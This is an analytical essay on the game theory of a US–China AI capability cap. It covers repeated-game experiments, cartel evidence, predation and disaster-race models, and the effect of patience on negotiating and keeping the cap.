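The results so far come mostly from people who had already played several games, and the chance of continuing affects beginners much less. For one set of payoffs, the estimates in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey imply that raising that chance from about 10 to 90 percent increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 percent in the first game, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth. Students learn over an hour of play, with new partners and no consequences carried over from earlier mistakes. The United States and China have long experience of other agreements, but they would be playing their first game about AI capabilities. This is probably the strongest reason not to read these percentages as forecasts.

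Good experiences encourage people to cooperate again. Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their partner in the previous game, usually a different person, had done so. People also cooperated more after a game that happened to last long. Smaller agreements that the two governments keep, such as the planned alerts about AI incidents, might also raise confidence in a cap, but the experiments can't show whether trust carries over from an easy agreement to a much harder one.

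Participants do appear to use the threat of punishment on which the theory depends. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that three strategies account for most play: always defecting, grim trigger, and tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat returns to cooperation once the other player does, so many participants who punish a breach do not punish it permanently.

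The experiments provide less evidence about patience in the ordinary sense, because they mostly change the chance of another round rather than how much people care about it. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared different ways of creating the same discount rate in the laboratory. Participants defected more and used grim trigger less where they expected longer interactions. If the source of discounting affects how students behave, an impatient leader and one who expects to lose the next election may also behave differently, even if their effective discount factors are equal.

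### Known last rounds and fast responses

According to the unravelling argument, a cap with a fixed expiry date should fail from the start. In practice, cooperation unravels slowly, if at all. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In every experiment, people gradually learned to cooperate with a cooperative partner up to some round and defect from then on. Once they played this way, they started defecting earlier and earlier as they gained experience, as the theory predicts.

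Learning to play this way also reduced early defections, so in games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose with practice even as cooperation near the end broke down. In two-round games, first-round cooperation stayed close to zero. When Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer experience, cooperation kept declining, but so slowly that it could remain substantial where the payoffs favoured it.

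Embrey and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. They compared two games of different lengths whose payoffs made cooperation equally attractive overall, and first-round cooperation was similar in both. This suggests that a longer game helps mainly because mutual cooperation has more time to pay off, while the loss from meeting a defector in the first round stays the same. So a ten-year cap should be easier to start than a two-year one, even if both have a known last year. The ten-year cap's final years would still be its weak point, and government analysts might work backwards from the expiry date faster than students do.

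When players can respond almost immediately, a fixed end date may not reduce cooperation. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, let 240 people switch between cooperating and defecting six or seven times a second. Some games had a known length and others a random length with the same average. In games of about 20 seconds, participants cooperated 63 percent of the time when they knew the length and 52 percent when they did not, the opposite of Dal Bó's result. In games of about a minute, the difference was not significant. Cooperation still dropped in the last few seconds of games with a known length, but the drop came later as participants gained experience.

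Bigoni and colleagues explain that a player gains very little by defecting when the other player can respond within a fraction of a second. They describe an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea that also suggests speed is important. When players could move only eight times in a game, they cooperated less than half as much as when they could move almost continuously. Bigoni and colleagues attribute the poor results of the short random games to slow learning, because a game that might end at any moment gives players noisy evidence about which strategy works best.

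AI developers would be much closer to the slow version, since uncovering a secret training programme could take months, and a rival would need more time to restart its own work. For a cap, these results are mainly a reason to detect violations sooner. People who saw only an imperfect signal of their partner's conduct also cooperated more when the signal was more reliable, according to work by Aoyagi and Fréchette that Dal Bó and Fréchette summarise.

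### An experiment with an AI race

In a July 2026 experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a company chose either safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5. Each race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, for an average of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies shared the prize. But winners and tied companies could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

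Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held, and people often chose unsafe development even at the highest risk.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was a response to the rival. In their fullest model, if two companies were level and the participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe as when it had played safe. The link with race position was less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just played safe, the one that had fallen behind was more likely to turn to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in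 only one of the two full models. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the associations as causal.

Every pair faced the same rule for when the race would end, so the experiment does not test whether a longer horizon makes people more cautious. Its payoffs also differ from those of a cap. Two companies that both developed unsafely earned 2 points each per round, while two that both played safe earned only 1, so the only benefit of mutual restraint was avoiding setbacks. A setback hit only the company that took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could harm everyone. The experiment does support the concern that a suspected breach could lead the other party to abandon restraint even if it would rather be safe.

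### Policy-makers and cartels

In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) showed hypothetical trade agreements to 509 students and 92 members of the American policy elite, and measured their patience and their skill at strategic games. More patient students were more likely to prefer treaties with many members and larger long-term benefits. The policy-makers showed similar patterns, which matters because people who negotiate treaties may think about the future differently from students. Adding enforcement made people more willing to ratify an agreement, but skill at anticipating others' moves had about twice as large an effect.

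This makes the student experiments somewhat more credible as a guide to how officials reason. But preferring to sign a treaty is different from keeping it when breaking it would bring an advantage, and trade agreements rarely involve a fear of permanent defeat. The study also measured personal patience, while a government's decision about a cap would depend on many people and on how long they expected to remain in power.

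Price-fixing cartels are a closer match in one respect, because their members are real firms that must keep a valuable agreement for years without a court to enforce it. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels in many industries. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but more often the trouble came from new competitors or from disagreement about how to adjust the deal when market conditions changed. Progress outside an AI cap would threaten the cap in the same way.

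If patience holds cartels together, high interest rates should break them up, because they make future profits worth less today. Levenstein and Suslow tested this on international cartels of recent decades in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011). They estimated the hazard rate of a break-up, separating the cartels that competition authorities ended from those that collapsed on their own. Market interest rates did not significantly affect how long a cartel lasted, but changes in individual member firms' discount rates did. So each AI company's financial position may be a better guide than market interest rates to whether it would keep a cap.

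The same study found that cartels were less likely to collapse on their own if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to do so if they had retaliated against suspected cheating. Retaliation may not have caused those collapses, since a cartel that needs to punish its members is already in trouble. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on the threat of a renewed race alone to hold a cap together.

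Evidence from cartels can make AI agreements look either harder or easier to keep than they are. Competition authorities try to break up cartels, whereas governments might help monitor an AI cap, and researchers mostly learn about modern cartels from the ones that were caught. But a firm whose partners cheat on a price agreement loses some sales and can usually recover by cutting its own price, while a company or country that discovers too late that a rival has broken an AI cap may be unable to recover.

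## Does the argument still work if one party could win for good?

A capability cap can still hold when one party could win for good, as long as breaking the cap is unlikely enough to bring that victory. Repeated-game reasoning does not require a game that might last forever, so a cap can hold even if superintelligence could one day end the contest. It fails when a party's chance of lasting dominance is worth more to it than continued restraint, however patient the parties are. The danger of losing control of one's own AI makes that chance less attractive. If a disaster would ruin both sides, they can sustain restraint once the risk is high enough, and patience helps them do so if the danger grows as the race goes on.

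### The end-state objection

A cap depends on the threat that if one side races, the other will race too. The threat is empty if the other side can no longer compete by the time it responds. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that superintelligence would make it empty. Whoever first built AI above some level of capability could use it to improve faster than anyone else could, until the others gave up. That party would need only an advantage that kept growing by itself, not immediate control of the world.

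In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. In a contest over AI, it would be an outcome that ends the contest permanently. The LessWrong writer contrasts this with the Cold War, when each side expected that the other could retaliate and that the contest would continue.

The writer concludes that the folk theorem can't support a pause, because the theorem requires some chance that the game never ends. If someone reaches the end state with probability p in a given round, the game continues past that round with probability 1 − p, and the chance that it lasts forever is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. That product stays above zero only if p shrinks fast enough for its sum over all rounds to be finite. The writer expects p to stay level or rise as computing power grows and more developers join the race.

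### A game that is certain to end

This condition is too strong. A game that continues with probability 0.9 after each round is certain to end eventually, with a 35 percent chance of lasting beyond ten more rounds and about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting beyond 50. But a party that doesn't otherwise discount the future has an effective discount factor of 0.9, well above the 0.5 needed to sustain the cap in the payoff table. Keeping the cap is worth 30 to that party, while a breach followed by a race is worth 14. Neither side can reason backwards from the last round, because neither knows which round will be the last.

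The laboratory evidence also contradicts the writer's condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette's games all had at least a one-in-four chance of ending after each round, yet students cooperated in 85 percent of first rounds in the treatment most favourable to cooperation.

The parties' incentive to keep a cap depends on how likely another round is each time they decide. A cap can therefore hold under a constant risk that the game will end, but it may not hold if that risk rises. If both sides knew that from some year onwards the risk would be too high for either to show restraint, they could reason backwards from that year as they would from a fixed expiry date.

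### When a player chooses the ending

The writer makes a better argument in a footnote. The folk theorem can accommodate a game that ends by chance, but in a race to superintelligence "it ends because a player chose to win". A random ending reduces the future value of keeping the cap and of breaching it by the same proportion. A breach that wins the race is worth more to the breacher, and the other side can no longer punish it.

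Game theorists have extended the folk theorem to stochastic games, in which players' actions can change the situation they face later. But *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) points out that these extensions all assume, in some form, that the starting situation doesn't matter too much, which excludes actions with irreversible effects. The standard theorems therefore neither guarantee that a cap is possible when one side can win for good nor show that it is impossible, so whether a cap is possible depends on the payoffs.

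A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* replies that there may be no human winner. If superintelligence escaped its builder's control, the party that breached the cap would lose along with everyone else, so it would have no reason to hurry. A pause would also give people time to learn how to build such systems safely. The writer accepts that the payoff from breaching the cap would then be uncertain, but doubts that this helps. Outsiders could not tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or for a secret race, and the parties most willing to cheat would be the most reckless.

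The commenter's reply works only on a party that believes in the danger. A government confident that it could control its own system would see a nearly certain prize rather than the gamble a more worried government would see. The commenter also concedes that the temptation to win would return as safety research succeeded, so a successful pause could be hardest to keep near its end.

The writer also claims that pausing is irrational even if inspectors could verify it. The argument uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A party's regret is the gap between what it gets and the best it could have got. A party that pauses might end up permanently subordinate to a rival, while a party that races and gets caught suffers a limited penalty, such as sanctions or a military strike. But this comparison leaves out the regret of building a system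 that destroys its own builder when a joint pause would have prevented it. If that loss is about as bad as subordination, the rule no longer favours racing. The writer also calls pausing a "dominated" strategy, meaning one that does worse whatever the other side does, but comparing worst cases can't establish that.

### How good a chance of winning breaks a cap?

We can put the lottery into the earlier calculation. Suppose a breach pays B in the first round, as before, and then settles the contest. With probability q the breacher has won for good and collects W in every later round. Otherwise it gets nothing, because a rival has won or because its own AI has caused a catastrophe. The breach is worth B + δqW/(1 − δ) on average, and keeping the cap pays at least as well when

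C/(1 − δ) ≥ B + δqW/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives the new critical discount factor:

δ ≥ (B − C)/(B − qW).

This formula differs from the original only in replacing N, the payoff from a race, with qW, the average payoff in each round after a breach. The table below keeps B = 5 and C = 3 and sets W at 6, twice what each party gets from mutual restraint.

| Chance that a breach wins for good (q) | Average later payoff per round (qW) | Critical discount factor |
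|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | No patience suffices |

At q = 0.1, the cap is slightly easier to keep than in the original game, where the critical discount factor was 0.5, because a failed breach now leaves the breacher with nothing instead of the 1 per round it would get from a race. The two games require the same discount factor when q is one in six. At q = 0.4, even the leader in the earlier example who counts the years after leaving office in full has an effective discount factor, 0.76, that is just too low to keep the cap. At q = 0.5, the breacher expects 3 in every later round, the same as under the cap, and has collected an extra 2 in the first, so no party that discounts the future at all would keep the cap.

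In general, patience cannot keep a party within the cap once qW, the chance of winning times the value of winning, reaches C, the value of mutual restraint. A party that valued lasting dominance at ten times mutual restraint would breach for a one-in-ten chance of winning. If it valued dominance at 100 times mutual restraint, a one-in-a-hundred chance would be enough. A leader who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything may therefore be impossible to deter, even if a breach would probably fail.

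The number q combines a party's judgements about how far it could get before the others noticed, whether that lead would be decisive, and whether it would stay in control of the result. Suppose it gives itself a 60 percent chance of getting far enough ahead. If it also sees a one-in-three chance of losing control of the system, q is 0.4 and the critical discount factor is 0.77. If it puts that chance at two in three, q is 0.2 and the critical discount factor falls to 0.53. So whether a moderately patient government keeps a cap could depend on the commenter's point.

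The threshold also depends on what happens if a breach fails. If a failed breach led to an ordinary race worth 1 per round, the cap would become impossible to sustain at q = 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the breacher would have less to lose.

The formula also assumes that a cap and a victory are equally durable, which favours the cap. Progress by a third country could make a cap useless, whereas lasting dominance would by definition survive. Suppose a party values next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's, the cap has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, and both parties get nothing once it fails. Keeping the cap is then worth 20.7. If a victory were just as fragile, the party would breach only if its chance of winning were above 44 percent, but if a victory lasted for ever, 14 percent would be enough. The LessWrong writer is therefore right that a risk of the game ending is more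 serious when one side can escape that risk by winning.

### Rivals who can eliminate each other

In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2017) proved a more general version of the objection. In his model, firms can share a market at high prices or fight a price war until a loser goes bankrupt and leaves for good. His historical examples include the steamboat trade between New Jersey and Manhattan in the 1820s. The Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point carried passengers for free and gave them dinner, and its weaker competitor eventually collapsed.

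Each firm's financial strength rises and falls at random, so the firms take turns being the stronger one. Wiseman shows that under certain conditions very patient firms cannot share the market. In every equilibrium, a price war starts almost immediately and continues until at most one firm is left. With two firms, this happens if the monopoly profit times the best chance of winning a firm ever gets is greater than half the profit from sharing. In the notation used for the cap, this is qW > C, nearly the same comparison as before, except that q is now a party's chance of winning at its strongest moment, which may be much higher than its chance today.

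A weak firm would promise its stronger rival a larger share of the profits to avoid a fight. But it would break that promise as soon as it became the stronger one. The strong firm foresees this and fights while it has the advantage. A cap between the United States and China could fail for the same reason. With the payoffs above, a 30 percent chance of winning would not tempt a sufficiently patient government to breach. But if each government expected its chance of winning to reach 60 percent at some point, whichever was ahead would have a reason to breach before it lost its lead.

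Wiseman extends the result to other games in which players can choose to end the contest, and he suggests that it applies naturally to wars between countries. The objection is therefore not specific to price wars, but it does depend on the size of the prize. In one of his examples, two firms serve different customers and together earn twice what either could earn as a monopolist, so neither gains from eliminating the other, even if it is certain to win.

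The objection also requires that losers can't recover. In an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business. No firm could drive another out for good, so the usual repeated-game reasoning applied. An AI developer that fell behind might likewise catch up by copying the leader's methods, in which case a breach would bring only a temporary lead, but nobody knows whether catching up would be possible with superintelligence.

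### A race towards a shared disaster

The permanent end state in Wiseman's model benefits whoever brings it about. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study nearly the opposite case, a race whose only permanent end state is a disaster that ruins both sides. This race is close to the one the LessWrong commenter described.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed, and the firms can't influence it.

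There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has a hazard rate that may stay constant or grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger immediately, because existing systems remain risky until safety research catches up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace (advance exactly as fast as safety does). A disaster would end both firms' profits for good.

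The value of pacing is what a firm expects to earn if both start level at the safety threshold and pace for ever. The value of racing is what it expects if they race for ever from the same position. If r is the discount rate, which measures how quickly payoffs lose value with delay, the two values per unit of current profit are

value of pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β)),

value of racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + h).

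Here h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would lower the value of racing as much as the changing hazard the firms would actually face. In the example, r is 3 and h is 0.9, so the value of pacing is 0.40 and the value of racing is 0.345. Both firms would be better off if both paced than if both raced, but each still has to find pacing worthwhile individually.

### Three ranges of risk

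If both firms pace instead of racing, they give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If the effective hazard is below this amount, racing is worth more than pacing. Either firm can then secure at least the value of joint racing by racing on its own, because a rival can't overtake a firm that is already at top speed, so the risk will be no higher and the firm's profit no lower than if both had raced. Permanent joint pacing is therefore impossible when the hazard is below 0.5, even if the firms threaten to punish each other for past conduct.

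A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example, while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. But it avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead, because the more capable firm determines the risk. Slowing down alone is not worth it if the effective hazard is below 1, so the best response to a rival that always races is to race too. If the hazard is above 1, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even against such a rival, so permanent mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

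| Effective hazard in the example | Is permanent mutual racing an equilibrium? | Is permanent joint pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Between the two cutoffs, each firm wants to hold back only if the other will, which is the trust problem described earlier. This range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more harm. Fierce competition makes it more likely that two firms will race even though both would prefer not to.

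Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the problem with a firm that is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The firm could slow down and let the rival catch up. If both then pace, their formula values the slowdown at about 0.370 per unit of current profit. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the slowdown is worth only 0.340, less than the 0.345 from racing from the start. Whether slowing down is worthwhile therefore depends on what the leader expects its rival to do after catching up.

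In this pacing equilibrium, the firms respond only to their current positions and do not punish past behaviour. The firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it when waiting is worthwhile. The leader won't wait if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because it would lose too much growth before safety caught up and would still face the danger in the meantime. Firms that begin pacing too late may therefore both be unwilling to stop.

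Fudenberg and Koh also examine grim trigger for a much wider range of profit functions. They assume that the hazard rate never exceeds the upper cutoff for slowing down alone, so the threat to race is always credible. Grim trigger then sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing at every capability level they would pass through. With the profits in the example, this requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5.

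This condition is simpler than the one for the payoff table because it has no term like B, the one-off gain from breaching first. A firm that speeds up gains nothing before its rival can respond, because each sees the other's progress immediately. With a detection lag, a firm could again gain by breaching first.

In the model, firms can keep an agreement with each other that still risks disaster. If the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and r plus the hazard is less than α, they can earn more than the value of pacing by taking turns, with one racing above the safety threshold while the other waits.

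Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is constant and safety advances at three quarters of the firms' top speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.4 would then make joint pacing possible. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance from safety, a racing equilibrium can still exist even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms, because the firms pull away from the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

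### Why patience helps only if the danger grows

A lower discount rate makes pacing easier to sustain when the danger grows with distance above the safety threshold. When the danger is constant above that threshold, the discount rate doesn't affect which of the two outcomes is an equilibrium.

Neither (1 − g)(α − β) nor (1 − g)α contains the discount rate, so patience can matter only by changing the effective hazard, which is a weighted average of the hazard rates that the firms would meet during a race. Discounting gives the later stages of the race less weight. If those stages are more dangerous, a patient firm arrives at a higher average because it discounts them less. Patience makes no difference to the average if the hazard never changes.

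In the example, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above the threshold. Recalculating the effective hazard with other discount rates shows how much patience can matter.

| Discount rate | Effective hazard if the danger grows | Equilibria if the danger grows | Equilibria with a constant hazard of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | Racing only | Racing and pacing |
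| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing only | Racing and pacing |

*"Racing" and "pacing" mean permanent mutual racing and permanent joint pacing. The discount rates are per unit of time in the model, which need not be a year.*

When the danger grows, very impatient firms can only race, and very patient ones will not race for ever. When the danger is constant, racing for ever and restraint are both possible at all three discount rates. The harm from racing and the extra growth it brings are then the same at every moment, so a firm does not need to look far ahead to compare them.

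In the ordinary repeated game, patience supports a cap because the punishment for a breach comes later than the gain. In this model the rival responds immediately, and patience helps because the worst danger comes later. An investor or government that persuaded AI companies to take a longer view would therefore have more effect if those companies also believed that each step beyond the safety threshold was riskier than the last.

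### What the disaster model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that the firms would lose in a disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be willing to pace at lower levels of risk, so restraint may be easier in this respect than it is in the model.

Other assumptions make restraint look easier. In the main version of the model, two firms have the same profit function and know exactly where the safety threshold is and how the danger grows beyond it. Real companies disagree about the danger. One might put the effective hazard at 0.3 and see no reason to pace, while another might put it at 1.2 and want to slow down whatever its rivals do. The model's firms can also resume development whenever they like, whereas in *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops cannot start again. A company that lost its best researchers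 or its investors during a pause could be closer to that situation.

The model also takes the speed of safety research as given. But AI companies do some of that research themselves and could speed it up by moving people and computing power from capability work. A cap might then raise the safety threshold as well as hold capability down, a benefit the model doesn't include.

The model's most important omission, for the LessWrong objection, is a permanent winner. A leader earns more while it is ahead, but no lead is ever large enough to shut the rival out for good. If one were, racing would be worth more, and only a greater risk of disaster would make either firm hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That is most plausible if each government fears uncontrolled AI more than it fears the other. If one government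 expected to control its superintelligence and use it to dominate the other, the situation would be closer to Wiseman's price war, in which the stronger side attacks while it can.

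## When does caring more about the future make restraint harder?

Patience makes a party more likely to keep a capability cap when a breach would bring immediate gains and later punishment. This should hold for a developer already at the frontier, which could probably profit from a breach within months. Patience is more likely to do harm where a breach would mean a secret programme that takes years to build, because a patient party may be more willing to spend money now for an advantage later. It is also more likely to do harm in negotiations between governments, where it can delay a cap. A government that expects to live with the terms for decades has good reason to hold out for better ones.

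### Holding out for better terms

The payoff table contains only one version of the cap, but real governments would have to choose among many and would disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this choice as a war of attrition, a contest in which the side willing to wait longer wins. Two states prefer either of two agreements to none, but each has a different favourite. Both go without the benefits of an agreement until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen agreement, with grim trigger as the threat and a lag before either can respond to a breach.

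The condition for keeping the agreement is the one already derived for a hidden breach, except that C, the payoff from mutual restraint, now depends on the agreement's terms. If a lopsided cap gave one party 2.5 a round and the other 3.5, the party with 2.5 would need a discount factor of at least 0.625 instead of 0.5. Patient parties can therefore sustain a wider range of caps, which also gives them more possible terms to disagree over.

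Suppose one proposed cap gives the United States a payoff of 3.5 a year and China 2.5, and the other cap reverses these payoffs. Until one side concedes, they race and each gets 1 a year. Conceding would give a side 2.5 a year, so it loses 1.5 a year by holding out. If the other side concedes instead, it gets an extra 1 in every later year, which is worth 1/r today at discount rate r. In Fearon's equilibrium, each side concedes at a hazard rate of 1.5r, which leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a moment longer. A concession by either side ends the standoff, so it lasts 1/(3r) years on average.

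| Discount factor | Lowest yearly payoff at which a party keeps a cap | Average standoff over the two caps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 2.84 | None, because neither cap would last |
| 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.9 years |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.5 years |
| 0.90 | 1.40 | 3.2 years |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | 6.5 years |

*Both parties have the same discount factor, and the response to a breach comes after one year.*

The leader in the running example has a discount factor of 0.54. At that level, whichever side got 2.5 would breach the agreement, so the two governments would gain nothing by arguing over these caps and would have to find a nearly equal one. At a discount factor of 0.95, either cap would last, but the governments could race for more than six years while deciding between them.

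These averages apply only if neither side gives in at once, though in the model one side can. The result depends even more on the assumption that the parties can't compromise. When bargainers know each other's interests and can propose any compromise, most models predict immediate agreement at every discount rate. Delay can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can hold out to show that it can do without one. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for that case.

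### Where to draw the line, and who stays ahead

Negotiators of an AI cap can adjust a perplexity limit in small steps, but they would find it harder to compromise between a ceiling and a speed limit. A ceiling above the best American model would let Chinese developers catch up, while a common speed limit would tend to preserve the American lead. The United States would therefore probably favour the speed limit and China the ceiling. The longer they expected the cap to last, the more each would stand to gain from getting its way.

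In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes the memo as evidence that Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. An American official who expects export controls on chips to weaken China's AI industry could make the same case for waiting.

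Monitoring was a problem too. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused on-site inspections and told an American envoy that inspectors couldn't resist spying. The two sides reached a limited test ban in 1963, when each could detect the other's atmospheric tests for itself. Satellites later made it possible to check limits on missiles, and the talks that produced the 1972 arms agreements were mainly about which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

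Fearon expects that when governments can't monitor an agreement, they will discuss monitoring, make vague commitments or not bargain at all. Governments are in roughly that position on AI in December 2026. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain part of why AI is hard to monitor in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. If Fearon is right, the hardest bargaining over a cap may begin only once governments can monitor it.

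The historical evidence for the effect of patience itself is weak. Fearon could not measure leaders' discount rates, so he used the expected life of an agreement as a rough substitute. Border disputes, in which any settlement is expected to last for generations, often continue for decades, while governments quickly agree to intervene together in currency markets. But borders also differ from exchange rates in many other ways, including how strongly the public feels about them.

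A standoff over AI could be shorter if the race grew more dangerous. If that danger lowered the payoff from racing from 1 to 0.5 a year, the average standoff at a discount factor of 0.95 would fall from 6.5 to 4.9 years. A shorter agreement could also shorten the standoff, because there is less to gain from winning the argument over its terms. A cap with a fixed end date would therefore be easier to reach, although it would be harder to keep because the parties know which period is the last.

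### Racing now to be stronger later

Patience can also make open conflict more attractive. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000), two rivals would both do better this year by settling, but winning a fight now brings an advantage that compounds.

For example, two rivals share something worth 10 a year. In peacetime each takes 5 and spends 2 on arms, which leaves 3. A war would destroy 4 of the first year's 10, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 6 and the full 10 in every later year. After subtracting the arms it has already bought, each side expects 1 in the first year. It then expects 5 a year, because the winner no longer needs arms. Fighting pays if

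1 + 5δ/(1 − δ) > 3/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ > 0.5. An impatient party settles and a patient one fights, the reverse of the usual result. The reason is that fighting has an immediate cost, whereas the breach in the earlier lottery over lasting dominance paid from the first round.

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found a similar effect in a model of conflict over time. The rivals waste more when they value the future more, when their resources could grow faster, or when conflict is more effective. AI could make resources grow faster and conflict more effective. If each system helps build the next, a small lead could grow, and a government that cared about the next 20 years would have more reason to race for that lead than one that cared only about the next two.

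Whether this applies to the United States and China depends on what the loser would have left. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend perfectly against them. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. In the example, if the loser survived and both sides had to keep arming, they would average 3 a year however they divided the 10. They get at least that much in peacetime, so fighting would not be worthwhile at any discount factor.

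A government might still race if it believed victory would be permanent. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Companies have nothing like a nuclear deterrent, and one that falls far enough behind can go bankrupt.

### A breach that costs now and pays later

A secret AI programme might need a hidden data centre, chips bought through intermediaries and researchers taken off other work, all before it produced anything useful. Suppose it costs 1 this year and then brings in 0.6 a year more than keeping the cap would, and nobody ever finds out. The later gains are worth 0.6δ/(1 − δ) today, so the breach pays if

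0.6δ/(1 − δ) > 1,

or δ > 0.625. For the leader in the running example, with a discount factor of 0.54, the gains are worth only 0.70, less than the cost. That leader keeps the cap. At 0.8 the gains are worth 2.4, so the more patient leader breaches.

The first leader's restraint, though, depends on the assumption that gains from the secret programme would end once outside progress made the cap pointless. The discount factor of 0.54 includes a 20 percent chance of that happening each year. If the gains continued, only the leader's own patience and chance of staying in office would matter. The discount factor would then be about 0.67, the gains would be worth 1.2, and the leader would do better by breaching the cap.

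The risk of discovery changes the result again. Suppose the programme reduces the breacher's payoff from 3 to 2 in the first year. The breacher then gets 5 a year for three years, until the others find out and everyone races and gets 1 a year.

| Discount factor | Value of keeping the cap | Value of the secret programme | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.29 | 4.10 | Keep the cap |
| 0.54 | 6.52 | 7.13 | Breach |
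| 0.80 | 15.00 | 13.81 | Keep the cap |

The temptation to breach an agreement is strongest at discount factors from about 0.35 to 0.75. Less patient parties are unwilling to accept the initial losses from a breach, and more patient ones care too much about the race that would follow its discovery. Making a leader somewhat more patient could therefore either cause a breach or prevent one, depending on how patient the leader was to begin with.

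### Why uncertain elections can reduce arms spending

With weapons programmes, too, a government pays now and benefits later. Garfinkel (1994), in *Domestic Politics and International Conflict*, argues that electoral uncertainty lowers a country's military spending for this reason, and that it also lowers its rivals' incentive to arm.

*Political Institutions and War Initiation* (Garfinkel, 2010) presents a two-period model in which a government that values future resources more buys more arms. Arms bought in the first period secure more resources in the second, but an election comes in between. If the opposition wins, it will spend those resources on things the incumbent values less. Suppose the incumbent values its own projects three times as highly as the opposition's and has an even chance of re-election. Future resources are then worth two thirds as much to it as to a ruler certain to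 stay in office, so it buys fewer arms.

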